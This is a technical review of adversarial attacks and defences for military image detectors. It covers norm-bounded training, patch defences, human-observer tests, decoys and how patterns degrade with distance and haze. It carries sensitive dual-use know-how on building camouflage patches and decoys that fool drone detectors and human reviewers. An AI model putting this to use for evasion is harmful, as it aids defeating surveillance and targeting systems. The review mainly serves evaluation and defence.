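In normal training, a computer shows the model labelled pictures and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds an attack to every round:

1. The computer takes a batch of labelled pictures.
2. It attacks each one with projected gradient descent, using the model's current weights and staying within epsilon.
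3. It shows the model the attacked pictures and calculates the loss against the original labels.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

If f is the model and θ stands for its weights, the training tries to find the θ that will

minimize E[max L(f(x + d; θ), y)], subject to ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's standard problem, and the developer minimizes the result. The formula doesn't include patches, paint or unfamiliar views. Any protection against them is a side effect, which might arise if the model stops using faint texture and relies more on an object's overall shape.

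### Digits on a free background

By mid-2018, despite many attempts, nobody had broken the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues when each pixel could change by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it under a different rule, that a person must still be able to read the digit. They treated bright pixels and their close neighbours as the digit and let the attack change all other pixels without limit. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

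Another attack was to draw a line at a random angle across the picture. It required no knowledge of the model or its training data, and the median number of attempts needed to cause an error was 6.

Raising epsilon would not have helped against the background attack, because an epsilon large enough to include the altered pictures would also include pictures of other digits. The defence therefore gave no protection against one easily described attack that leaves the digit readable. It is less clear whether it gave any protection against the lines, because a median of 6 is hard to interpret without the same figure for an undefended model.

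The background attack also gives the attacker more freedom than a truck crew has, since it sets each background pixel exactly.

### Glasses and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested bounded training against two well-known physical attacks: an adversarial pattern on glasses frames, meant to defeat face recognition, and stickers on a stop sign.

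The frames cover only 6.5% of the picture, but the best model with bounded training recognized fewer than 40% of faces once the attack was strong enough. Without any attack, it recognized fewer than 70%, at least 20 points below the original model. On stop signs, most versions of bounded training were at best marginally better than no defence, and the best version was less than 50% accurate against stronger attacks.

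Wu and colleagues then checked whether the training had failed, and found that the model had learned to resist the attack it was trained on. Under small changes of up to 8/255, the original face model got every picture wrong, while a model trained in stages up to 16/255 still got 73.6% right. The glasses were a different attack, and the models trained in stages did worse against them than one trained directly at 8/255.

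A second defence, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common answer. It can certify robustness to small L2 changes. It scored slightly above 60% against the stickers, better than bounded training, but below 20% against the glasses, and often close to zero.

Wu and colleagues proposed training on rectangles instead. Their method slides a grey rectangle over each picture to find where it does the most harm, then fills it with an adversarial pattern whose pixel values can change by up to half the full range. The rectangles covered about 10% of each face picture and 5% of each sign. The rest is ordinary adversarial training.

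The resulting model recognized over 90% of the stickered stop signs. It still recognized every clean stop sign, and it recognized about 95% of traffic signs overall, compared with nearly 99% for the original model. The rectangle-trained face model also beat both other defences against the glasses and withstood patches covering a fifth of the picture.

Protection against rectangular patterns can carry over to attacks with other shapes, such as glasses frames. This seems to happen when both attacks share the important feature, which here is a strong pattern confined to a small area. The result is therefore more reassuring about patches on military trucks than about trucks repainted from end to end.

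The test set had only 40 stop signs, but a gap of more than 40 points is too large to be due to chance. A bigger weakness is that Wu and colleagues pasted the glasses and stickers into digital pictures. They argue that real stickers would be less effective because they have to work from several viewpoints, so the defence should do at least as well outdoors. This is reasonable about the attacker's difficulties, but distance and blur also make the object itself harder to recognize, so a defence that works on clear pictures may have a smaller margin on poor ones.

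### Attacks that the model has never met

Two attacks are too few to answer the question in general. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack and tested each model against the kinds it wasn't trained on. Their main score covers the six attacks other than the usual L2 and L-infinity ones. One warps the image, one alters its compressed form, one adds optimized fog, one adds optimized snow, one covers the image with striped Gabor noise, and one is a norm-bounded attack using L1.

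For each attack A, they measured a model's accuracy at six strengths and compared it with the best accuracy that training against A itself could achieve:

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies).

A score of 100 means that the model does as well as one prepared for that specific attack. The table shows some of the results on a dataset with 100 object classes. Epsilon is measured in brightness steps out of 255, and the L2 limits use the same scale.

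| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, epsilon 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, epsilon 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, epsilon 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, epsilon 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, epsilon 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
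| L2, epsilon 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

The second row is probably the best evidence for norm bounds. Training at an epsilon of 4 tripled the score against unfamiliar attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points.

The rows below it show that ranking models by L-infinity robustness can be misleading. Training at L-infinity 16 instead of 8 improved that robustness but made the model worse at everything else. On the usual benchmark, a buyer would prefer the model trained at L-infinity 16 to the one trained at L2 2,400, though the L2 model is more accurate on ordinary pictures and much better against the other six attacks.

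Kang and colleagues also found that L2 training helped considerably against every unfamiliar attack except fog. That exception matters for military use because fog is the closest of the six attacks to smoke. Training against L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice as much computing and raised the average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised an undefended model's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

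Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023) rewrote the paper under the same title, with 18 new attacks and a harder test. Each attack adjusts a set of hidden settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and a norm limits how far those settings may move. Because the limit, epsilon, now applies to the settings instead of the pixels, the picture can change a great deal. A study with human judges checked that people could still recognize the objects.

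The main score is now plain accuracy, averaged over eight medium-strength attacks on the full ImageNet set. ResNet-50, a widely used older network, scored 1.6% after normal training, 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training. Both kinds of bounded training also improve this score, but the resulting models still misclassify most of the attacked images.

Carlini and colleagues had expected a model that fails under small changes to fail under realistic attacks too. The newer network ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 0% under L-infinity attacks of 4/255 but 19.2% against the eight unfamiliar attacks, nearly twice the score of the ResNet-50 with L-infinity training. Since 19.2% is still poor, the expectation holds if robust means reliable, but it doesn't work for choosing between models.

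The two networks differ in size, design and training data, so a fairer comparison keeps the design fixed. The earlier break-even rule can then be applied to unfamiliar attacks. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, a defence pays when

p > g / (g + kh),

where p is the attack rate, and g and h are the points lost and gained, as before. The table applies this to figures from Kaufmann and colleagues.

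| Model and training | Points lost on ordinary pictures | Points gained on unfamiliar attacks | Break-even attack rate, equal costs | Break-even attack rate, attack errors cost 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 21.6 | 8.4 | 72% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, L2 limit 5 | 20.0 | 12.3 | 62% | 14% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity limit 4/255 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 38% | 6% |

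With all errors weighted equally, the break-even rate for ImageNet at 4/255 is about 15% for attacks of the kind used in training and two to five times as high for unfamiliar attacks. A drone approaching a prepared crew might face attacks at such rates, but the figures apply only if the crew's measures resemble the eight attacks on average.

Robustness to small perturbations may not protect against a particular attack, because average accuracy across the eight attacks hides large differences. One of them, Kaleidoscope, lays coloured polygons over the picture and optimizes their colours and edges. It is arguably the closest of the eight to disruptive paint. ResNet-50's accuracy against Kaleidoscope was 0.0% after normal training, 0.7% after L-infinity training and 0.3% after L2 training. Against the snow attack, L-infinity training raised accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6%.

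DINOv2, a large model trained on a vast set of unlabelled images, had the best result against Kaleidoscope, 46.2%, and the highest average, 27.7%. It classified 86.1% of ordinary images correctly. A buyer with limited money may therefore gain more from a better base model than from bounded training, although the two can be combined. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, a data-augmentation method, to bounded training at 8/255 raised accuracy against unfamiliar attacks from 41.4% to 47.4%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 84.3% to 87.1%.

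### When a model becomes too insensitive

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways to fool a classifier with a slight change to a picture. The familiar way is to change the model's answer while the object stays the same. The opposite way is to turn the picture into something else without changing the model's answer.

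Tramèr and colleagues report that defences against small changes that wrongly alter a model's answer make the model worse at responding to small changes that alter the image's true class. They broke leading models, including some with certificates, using changes so small that the models were provably robust to them. Human judges said the altered images showed a different class, but the certified models kept their original answers, as guaranteed, and were therefore wrong.

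The faint truck in the earlier example creates the same conflict. An image halfway between the truck image and one of bare ground is within the perturbation limit of both, so a model that was correct and robust around each would have to classify it as both "truck" and "nothing".

Adversarial training on faint objects could therefore make a model worse at detecting them. In step 2, the attack may draw the outline of a faint truck on bare ground, and step 3 then trains the model to report that nothing is there. After enough such examples, the model may learn to overlook real objects that differ from the ground by only a few brightness levels. An enemy could then hide a truck with a well-chosen coat of ordinary paint, without designing an adversarial pattern.

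The severity of this problem depends on how much the truck contrasts with its background. It should be minor for a dark truck on snow and serious for one that already blends in. A developer can reduce the risk by lowering epsilon for faint objects, or by leaving out attacked pictures in which people can no longer find the truck.

### Defences built for patches

Developers of object detectors have mostly tried instead to find the patch and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 such defences on 11 detectors for the task of finding people. Its dataset contains 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, far more than earlier collections such as APRICOT.

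None of the 11 defences is norm-bounded adversarial training, so the benchmark does not directly test whether such training also protects against patches. Zheng and colleagues note that older defences against faint perturbations, such as removing noise or rescaling the picture, are less effective against patches. The benchmark also shows how well specialized defences perform, which is the standard that norm-bounded training would have to meet.

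Without a defence, patches designed to hide people reduced the detectors' average precision for people to about 31 out of 100. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to about 77. PAD came very close but needed around 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a drone that has to react to live video.

Patches that look like natural pictures were weaker attacks, leaving average precision above 70 without any defence. But they were also harder to remove, and several defences barely improved average precision against them. Attackers who knew how the other defences worked could get around many of them.

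In their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their larger collection of patches, then tested them against two clothing patterns that were not in it.

| Defence | Cloak pattern, before and after retraining | T-shirt pattern, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 → 71 | 34 → 64 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18 → 22 | 8 → 38 |
| NAPGuard | 52 → 73 | 50 → 71 |

The figures are average precision for people. Training on many patches clearly helped against new ones, though the gain ranged from 4 to 67 points. As with the rectangles, the important similarity between the new attacks and the training attacks was that all were visible patterns confined to part of the picture. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that individual defences for classifiers tend to suit particular attacks and that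 none covers them all.

Defences that did well in digital tests mostly also did well when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches. One exception was PAD, which fell behind many rivals because it mistook people for patches and erased them. A digital test could miss the same fault in a defence meant for trucks, particularly if the trucks carry markings or camouflage that look like patches.

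### A test for military detectors

These experiments use faces, signs, household objects and pedestrians, and most of the attacks are digital. To find out whether robustness to small perturbations protects military detectors against other attacks, researchers would have to train one detector in several ways and test every version on the same physical targets.

Three versions would be enough to start with: one trained normally, one trained on norm-bounded attacks and one trained on confined patterns such as rectangles. All three should have the same design and training pictures. They should also be about equally accurate on ordinary footage, because otherwise a difference under attack might only reflect a difference in general quality. Kang and colleagues got their best results at moderate limits and with L2, so the norm-bounded version should be the best of several, not just the one with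 the largest epsilon.

The attacker also has to adapt to each detector. A pattern designed against the normal detector may fail against the other two merely because it was made for a different model. The testers would therefore need five identical trucks: three painted with patterns, one for each detector, a fourth in standard camouflage, and a fifth with no camouflage. A drone would only have to film each truck once under each set of conditions, since all three detectors can process the same recordings.

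Using the same recordings also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the two detectors disagree on 20 of 100 separate recordings, and the bounded version finds the truck in 15 of those while the normal version finds it in the other 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Frames from the same recording would not count as separate cases.

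Evaluators should judge each detector by its worst result across the three patterns, because an enemy with a captured drone would choose the pattern that works best. If the detector trained on bounded perturbations still beats the normally trained one, a buyer can treat scores on small perturbations as some evidence of performance on painted trucks. If only the detector trained on confined patterns does better, the buyer should ask for that training and can ignore the benchmark at 8/255, except for systems whose image data an intruder could alter.

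## Does an attacker need to escape human notice?

A pattern that defeats every detector can still fail if a person who sees the same image finds it odd. Some researchers therefore treat human suspicion, rather than epsilon, as the real limit on an attacker. For example, *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Kong, Liang and Ren, 2024) describes its method as a double attack, on the detector and on the human eye. Whether an attacker has to fool the human eye depends on what people get to see, which varies considerably between military systems.

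### Imperceptible and inconspicuous

A change is imperceptible if nobody can tell the altered picture from the original, and inconspicuous if it arouses no suspicion even when people see it clearly. A truck repainted from green to brown is visibly different but looks ordinary, because armies routinely repaint trucks. Research papers often fail to distinguish the two. For example, Wang and colleagues define adversarial examples as noise that people cannot see, but the physical attacks in their survey include hats, glasses and patterned clothing.

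Kong and colleagues use a standard colour-difference formula to measure how closely a patch matches the ground. A value of about 1 is the smallest difference people can see side by side. Two earlier patches differed from their surroundings by 56 and 58, while the best match among the team's own patches differed by 6.6. Anyone comparing that patch with the ground would still see the difference, but at a glance it might pass for a dirty roof.

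Researchers can also measure how much an object stands out by testing people. In a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) asked observers to look far from a camouflaged person in a picture, then move their gaze closer until they could recognize the person. The angle between the gaze and the person at that moment, called the identification conspicuity, is small for good camouflage because the observer has to look almost straight at the person.

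This angle measures how visible an object is, not whether an observer would find it suspicious. The difference matters little for a hidden truck, because an observer who hasn't seen the truck can't suspect it. It matters more for a decoy, which observers must see and believe is real.

### Nobody watching

When a drone follows a truck without a link to its operator, only software processes the picture, so the truck's crew could use a conspicuous color such as bright pink if it fooled the software. A test that allowed only natural-looking patterns would underestimate what the crew could do.

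But an operator is usually watching at the start of the same flight, and a bright pattern makes the truck easier to pick as a target. A crew could keep a patterned sheet rolled up and pull it over the truck when the jamming starts, if it knew when that happened and had enough time. Human notice still matters when a drone searches entirely by itself, because a pattern that hides the truck from that drone's software may attract the attention of the next drone's pilot.

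Experiments on the APRICOT photographs suggest that software can also detect patches in place of a person. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, several defences had trouble removing patches that looked like natural pictures. An ordinary appearance may therefore help an attacker even when no person is involved, but how conspicuous the patch can be then depends on the software's settings rather than on human judgement.

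### People reviewing only the detections

In RAND's scenario, people check only what the model has detected, so nobody sees a truck that the model misses. A pattern meant to hide a truck can therefore be obvious to the human eye, but a decoy has to fool the model and then a person.

Spot checks weaken this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues write that the time an army needs to notice an attack on its AI varies greatly and depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people check the data. Suppose the enemy puts a pattern on 100 trucks, each truck appears in one unflagged picture a day, and analysts check 1% of those pictures at random. If everyone who sees the pattern recognizes it as an attack, the chance of discovery on the first day is 63%. If only one viewer in ten recognizes it, the chance falls to about 10% a day, and the pattern has an even chance of going unnoticed for a week.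 An ordinary-looking pattern can therefore give the enemy more time before the other side retrains the model, even though looking ordinary doesn't affect whether the model misses a particular truck.

A decoy has to fool both the model and the human reviewer, so its chance of success is the product of the two chances. A decoy that fools the model 90% of the time and the reviewer 10% of the time succeeds in 9% of cases. One that fools the model only 60% of the time but the reviewer 70% of the time succeeds in 42%. An enemy who wants to draw fire should therefore accept a lower chance of fooling the model to make the decoy more convincing to the reviewer.

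An enemy who only wants to waste the reviewers' time can be less careful. Dismissing 500 crude decoys takes a reviewer less than an hour and a half at ten seconds each, but almost 17 hours at two minutes each.

A reviewer may also trust the model too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own checks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave participants a monitoring task, some with a usually reliable computer aid and some without. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when it was contradicted by other instruments they knew to be reliable.

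If image analysts behave the same way, a high-confidence label such as "rocket launcher" makes a mediocre decoy more convincing. This is an inference from a laboratory task that used no military imagery. Reviewers who have already seen many decoys may instead distrust every detection.

Reviewers may also have better tools than the camera that produced the detection. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues) describes a 2025 field trial by the Czech University of Defence in which 23 students looked for six objects, including two decoy mortars, one made of logs and the other from a black plastic tube. The students started with the naked eye and then chose among other tools, including binoculars, a spotting scope with up to 70 times magnification, thermal devices and a drone, with up to three minutes for each. A pattern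 designed for one camera would also have to get past a reviewer who can switch between tools like these.

### People watching the whole feed

When people watch everything the sensor records, a bright pattern may reveal the truck it was meant to hide. It can still be worth using if it weakens the detector enough. Let d be the chance that the detector finds the truck in standard camouflage and h the chance that a person does, and let d′ and h′ be the same chances with the pattern. If the two search independently and either can raise the alarm, the truck stays hidden with probability (1 − d)(1 − h). The pattern helps as long as

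h′ < 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h) / (1 − d′).

The table is based on the assumptions that people find the truck in standard camouflage 30% of the time and that the pattern reduces the detector's chance of finding the truck to 20%.

| Detector's chance of finding the truck in standard camouflage | Human chance of finding the patterned truck below which the pattern helps |
|---|---|
| 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 56% |
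| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 91% |

The crew can therefore accept a very conspicuous pattern when the detector is good, because standard camouflage would have failed anyway, but only a barely conspicuous one when the detector is poor. This calculation omits the risk that a person who finds an oddly patterned truck will also work out that somebody is attacking the detector, and warn others.

People watching a display may not search it independently of the software. Vitoul and colleagues cite Gardony and colleagues (2022), who found that when a display highlights some objects too strongly, observers can concentrate on those and overlook the rest. A detector that draws boxes around five vehicles might therefore help hide a sixth that it missed, even a brightly painted one. Because the effect depends on the display's design, a trial using pictures without highlighting would not reveal it.

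### What an ordinary appearance costs

Kong and colleagues tested patches for car roofs in digital drone pictures, using four versions of the YOLOv5 detector. They set each detector's mAP on unaltered pictures to 100, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Their comparison includes two patches by Shrestha and colleagues and by Thys and colleagues, each in its original colours and again with the main colour of the surroundings mixed in. It also includes a patch by Hu and colleagues, which starts from a realistic picture and has an L-infinity limit on how far it may move from that picture. Kong and colleagues tried a loose limit and a tight one. The table averages the results over the four detectors.

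| Patch | Original colours or loose limit | Terrain colour or tight limit | Share of the advantage over a random patch that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | 6.9 | 10.1 | 32% |
| Thys and colleagues | 10.9 | 14.5 | 59% |
| Hu and colleagues | 6.0 | 11.7 | 52% |
| Random patch | 17.1 | – | – |

A random patch already lowers the score to 17.1 on a scale of 100, presumably because any patch that covers 30% of a vehicle hides much of it. Optimizing the patch lowers the score further, but the restrictions remove three to six points of that further drop, which is between a third and three fifths of it.

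Kong and colleagues make their patches with an image generator guided by a text description such as "desert, sand, camouflage". The description keeps the colours close to the terrain, while the attack can still vary the texture. Their patch with a colour difference of 13.1 averaged 7.7, nearly as strong as the best unrestricted patches. The closer match, with a difference of 6.6, averaged 11.9, a weaker result. The two patches were designed against different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that a better match weakens the attack.

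Kong and colleagues then photographed model cars with a two-centimetre patch covering the roof. On grass, the detector scored an mAP of 27.4 with their patch and 30.8 with an earlier patch that ignored the terrain. They attribute the inconspicuous patch's stronger effect to the colour match. This is weak evidence that a patch can look ordinary without being less effective, because the gap is small, the test used model cars and a single detector, and they report no score for a random patch on the same cars. In the digital test, a random patch reduced that detector's score to 26.3, while their own patch reduced it to 11.6.

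The study also uses no human observers. Kong and colleagues judge how natural a patch looks by its colour difference and by a map of the areas to which ResNet-50, an image classifier, responds most strongly. They use this map as a stand-in for human attention, but it is a doubtful one because patches of this kind exploit differences between neural networks and people.

Looking natural can weaken an attack much more on other targets. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, natural-looking patches hid people far less well than other patches did. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) limits the colours, resolution and altered area of patterns on vehicles seen from above, and also finds that more practical attacks perform worse.

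Camouflage designers instead start with patterns meant to blend in. Gulrez, Culpepper and colleagues (2024), in *VSAI*, use generative AI to produce a new camouflage pattern in 1.21 seconds. On street scenes, the patterns reduced the YOLOv8 detector's mAP to 7.2% at a 50% overlap threshold. If people also find such patterns hard to see, an attacker might not have to choose between fooling people and fooling detectors, but mAP doesn't measure how well people see them.

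### Human and machine observers on the same pictures

The TNO study is one of the few to test people and a detector on the same pictures. Van der Burg and colleagues inserted a man in a camouflage suit into photographs of Dutch dunes and of Amsterdam. Each suit used colours from one of the two places, either as a single average shade or in an irregular fractal pattern. Six observers searched 64 of the pictures, and YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, produced a confidence score for the presence of a person in each.

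The detector's confidence rose with conspicuity (rank correlation 0.76, where 1 means the same order) and fell with the time people needed (correlation −0.65). Van der Burg and colleagues conclude that such a detector could partly replace human observers in camouflage tests. If this agreement also held for adversarial patterns, an attacker who fooled the detector would usually fool people as well.

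The correlations probably overstate the agreement between people and detectors. The man appeared at eight places in each scene and was smaller where he was farther away. Both people and detectors find small figures harder to spot, so their results could correlate because of distance even if they disagreed about every suit. A fairer measure would compare the four suits at the same place.

Both the observers and the detector did worse when the suit's colours came from the scene behind it. In the dunes, people took an average of 0.88 seconds to find a suit in matching colours and 0.67 seconds to find one in city colours. But the high-contrast fractal suit in dune colours fooled only the detector at close range, not the people. Against the city background, the detector's confidence in detecting it rose with distance. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the dark pattern seemed to remove an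 arm or another part of the body, and that the software needs most of the body while people can recognize a person from fragments. An attacker who cares only about the detector would look for patterns that fool it even when people can still spot the wearer.

A second test used 14 frames from a film of a soldier walking through a wood. The correlation with conspicuity was 0.58, and the correlation with search time, −0.30, was too weak to distinguish from chance. People always found the soldier in less than a second, so the test provides little evidence about well-hidden targets. Two of the six observers co-wrote the study, and none had a military background. The small number of observers is a greater weakness than their lack of military experience, which has no consistent major effect on the distance at which observers detect a target, according to NATO guidelines that the US Army cites.

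Camouflage researchers increasingly treat people and software as separate threats. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, reports that features that stand out to people do not necessarily matter to AI, and looks for the best compromise between the two. *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage* (2025), a review from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, recommends that tests cover both. SPIE's *Target and Background Signatures XI* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on camouflage and detection, has a session on AI and "counter-AI" with two papers on adversarial patches. Van der Burg and colleagues note that a pattern that works best against one detector may not work against another, which complicates all such compromises.

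### Small changes can sway people too

Even faint perturbations that fool software can sometimes fool people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations that worked on several models at once and showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures when asked to choose between two classes.

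In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

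Both experiments measured a slight bias in forced choices, which weakens the assumption that a change within epsilon does not affect human judgement. They also suggest that an attack on software can bias people in the same direction, which would make it easier to fool both. They do not show that a faint pattern can make an analyst overlook a truck, and an analyst can usually look again.

### An observer test in place of epsilon

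If people watch the feed, a tester can use them to set the limit. Let h(a) be the share of observers who find the truck after the crew has taken measures a, and h(a₀) the share who find it in standard camouflage. With the notation used earlier for physical attacks, the attacker has to

maximize E[L(s(a, c), y)], subject to h(a) ≤ h(a₀) + τ.

Here τ is the extra conspicuousness the attacker will accept. A τ of 0.1 means the attacker accepts ten more observers in a hundred finding the truck. A soldier can judge what that means, unlike a value of epsilon.

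Armies already know how to measure h. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage Performance Testing Using Observers* (2016) describes trials with up to 24 observers in separate booths. Blinds block their view between runs, and each observer points a sight at what they think is the target. The sight records the direction to within a twentieth of a degree. Some runs contain no target, so observers can't assume there is one. The main result is the range at which half the observers detect the target. A tester could state τ in metres too. For instance, if that range is 400 metres for standard camouflage, the tester could allow any pattern with a range of no more than 440 metres.

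The procedure would need to cover observation from above, which it doesn't do now, although it mentions that aircraft could collect the pictures. It would also need a different test for decoys and for trucks disguised as something harmless, because it measures detection, which is the right test only for hiding. Observers should see a mixture of ordinary and altered objects and say which ones they would report as suspicious. The U.S. Army also describes a quicker method in which observers rate how well an object blends in, but warns that the ratings are more subjective and their military relevance is hard to explain.

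The number of patterns is a greater obstacle, because an optimizer may try thousands before it settles on one, and no army can run an observer trial for each. Software that predicts human judgements could replace those trials. *SeamCam*, an automatic camouflage score, agreed with 78.8% of human judgements about which of two pictures made the camouflaged subject harder to find, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison involved 94 people, but the project's benchmark consists of animals, not military targets. *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, used 18,000 computer-generated camouflage pictures in human search trials and trained a model to predict how hard a new design would be to detect.

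Using such a predictor to set the limit on conspicuousness creates a new weakness, because the optimizer would search for patterns that the predictor wrongly rates as inconspicuous, just as it searches for errors in the detector. Testers can use the predictor to narrow down the designs, but people should judge the final ones.

To measure how much conspicuousness hurts an attacker, researchers could photograph one truck from the air at 24 places, each time in four finishes: standard camouflage, an optimized pattern in any colours, an optimized pattern in terrain colours, and a random pattern in terrain colours. The random pattern would show how much of the effect comes from optimization. Each of 24 observers would see every place once, with six places in each finish, along with some empty scenes. That gives 144 views per finish, enough to distinguish differences of about 12 percentage points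 from chance if the views are roughly independent. The detector would process the same pictures.

A second group of 24 should search the pictures with the detector's boxes drawn on them. Comparing the groups would show whether the boxes distract people from a truck the detector missed. A third group could review only the detections, including some decoys, and decide which to accept.

The results would give d, h, d′ and h′ for each pattern. If the pattern with unrestricted colours hides the truck more often than the terrain-coloured one, even from people who watch the whole feed, the attacker has no reason to make the pattern look ordinary, and a test that requires natural-looking patches is too lenient. If the terrain-coloured pattern does better, testers should limit how conspicuous patches can be for systems where people watch the whole feed, but still allow any colours for drones that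 make their final approach alone.

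## Do adversarial patterns survive distance, angle and limited resolution?

A pattern can affect a detector only if the camera records enough of it, whether or not people find it conspicuous. Distance, a slanted view and a coarse sensor all reduce the number of pixels covering the pattern. In aerial tests of printed patterns, one team's patches had no effect in any frame of its drone footage, while another team's greatly lowered a detector's confidence from heights of 40 and 60 metres. Much of the difference probably comes from how well each team matched its pattern to the size it would appear in the camera's image.

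### How many pixels a patch receives

The ground sample distance is the width of scene that one image pixel covers. For a surface that faces the camera, it is

ground sample distance = range × pixel pitch / focal length,

where the pixel pitch is the spacing of the light-sensitive cells on the sensor. Dividing the width of a patch by this distance gives the number of pixels across it. The table assumes a patch 1.2 metres wide, a 50-millimetre lens and a pixel pitch of 3.45 micrometres.

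| Range | Ground sample distance | Pixels across the patch, face-on | Pixels in the narrowed direction at 60 degrees from face-on | Pixels along a 6-metre truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 8.3 mm | 145 | 72 | 725 |
| 1 km | 69 mm | 17 | 9 | 87 |
| 5 km | 345 mm | 3.5 | 1.7 | 17 |

Tilting a patch away from the camera shrinks its apparent size in one direction in proportion to the cosine of the angle, so a 60-degree tilt halves it. A pattern on a truck's roof shrinks far more when a drone approaches at low height. A drone 100 metres up and 1 kilometre away sees the roof at about 84 degrees from face-on, and the patch appears 17 pixels wide but less than 2 pixels high. The crew would therefore also need a pattern on the truck's side.

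The number of pixels across the patch depends on the lens and sensor as well as the range. A 500-millimetre lens at 5 kilometres gives the same 35 pixels as a 50-millimetre lens at 500 metres, so the height of a test flight is of little use without the lens and sensor details. A thermal camera with a pixel pitch of 12 micrometres would get only 5 pixels across the patch at 1 kilometre. Many detectors also shrink each frame before processing it. Reducing the width from 1,920 to 640 pixels leaves a third of the pixels across the patch. With the 50-millimetre lens, that is about 48 at 120 metres, 6 at 1 kilometre and 1 at 5 kilometres.

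A camera needs at least two pixels to record each pair of black and white stripes. If the stripes are narrower, each pixel collects light from both colours and records grey, or the picture shows a coarser pattern that isn't there. A patch 17 pixels wide can therefore show at most eight pairs of stripes, and one 3.5 pixels wide can show only one.

A crew can respond by painting larger squares. If a 1.2-metre patch has 50 squares along each side, each square is 24 millimetres wide and covers one pixel in the example camera at about 350 metres. With eight squares along each side, that range grows to about 2.2 kilometres. But larger squares leave the optimizer fewer designs to choose from. A patch of three by three squares in four paints has only 262,144 possible designs, and perhaps none of them fools the detector.

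As distance increases, the truck and the patch shrink in the image at the same rate, but the truck starts out larger. The detector can therefore probably still find the truck at some distances where the pattern has lost most of its detail.

### Blur, haze and compression

These pixel counts assume a picture with no blur. Even a flawless lens spreads a point of light into a small disc. At an aperture of f/4, the disc is about 5.4 micrometres wide for green light, or 1.6 pixels of the example camera. Movement adds more blur. A drone flying sideways at 15 metres per second moves 3 centimetres during a 1/500-second exposure, which smears the patch by nearly four pixels at 120 metres but by less than half a pixel at 1 kilometre. Vibration that turns the camera blurs the picture by the same number of pixels at any range.

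Haze reduces the difference between light and dark squares. Along a level path through even haze, the share of the difference that reaches the camera is roughly

e^(−3.9 × range / visibility).

When visibility is 10 kilometres, 95% of a pattern's contrast remains at 120 metres, 68% at 1 kilometre and 14% at 5 kilometres. Two paints that differ by 200 brightness steps up close therefore differ by only 28 at 5 kilometres. Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the noise.

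Compression removes some of the remaining detail. The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores fine detail in each block less precisely than coarse detail. It also usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness. A patch 17 pixels wide spans about two blocks and has about nine colour samples across it.

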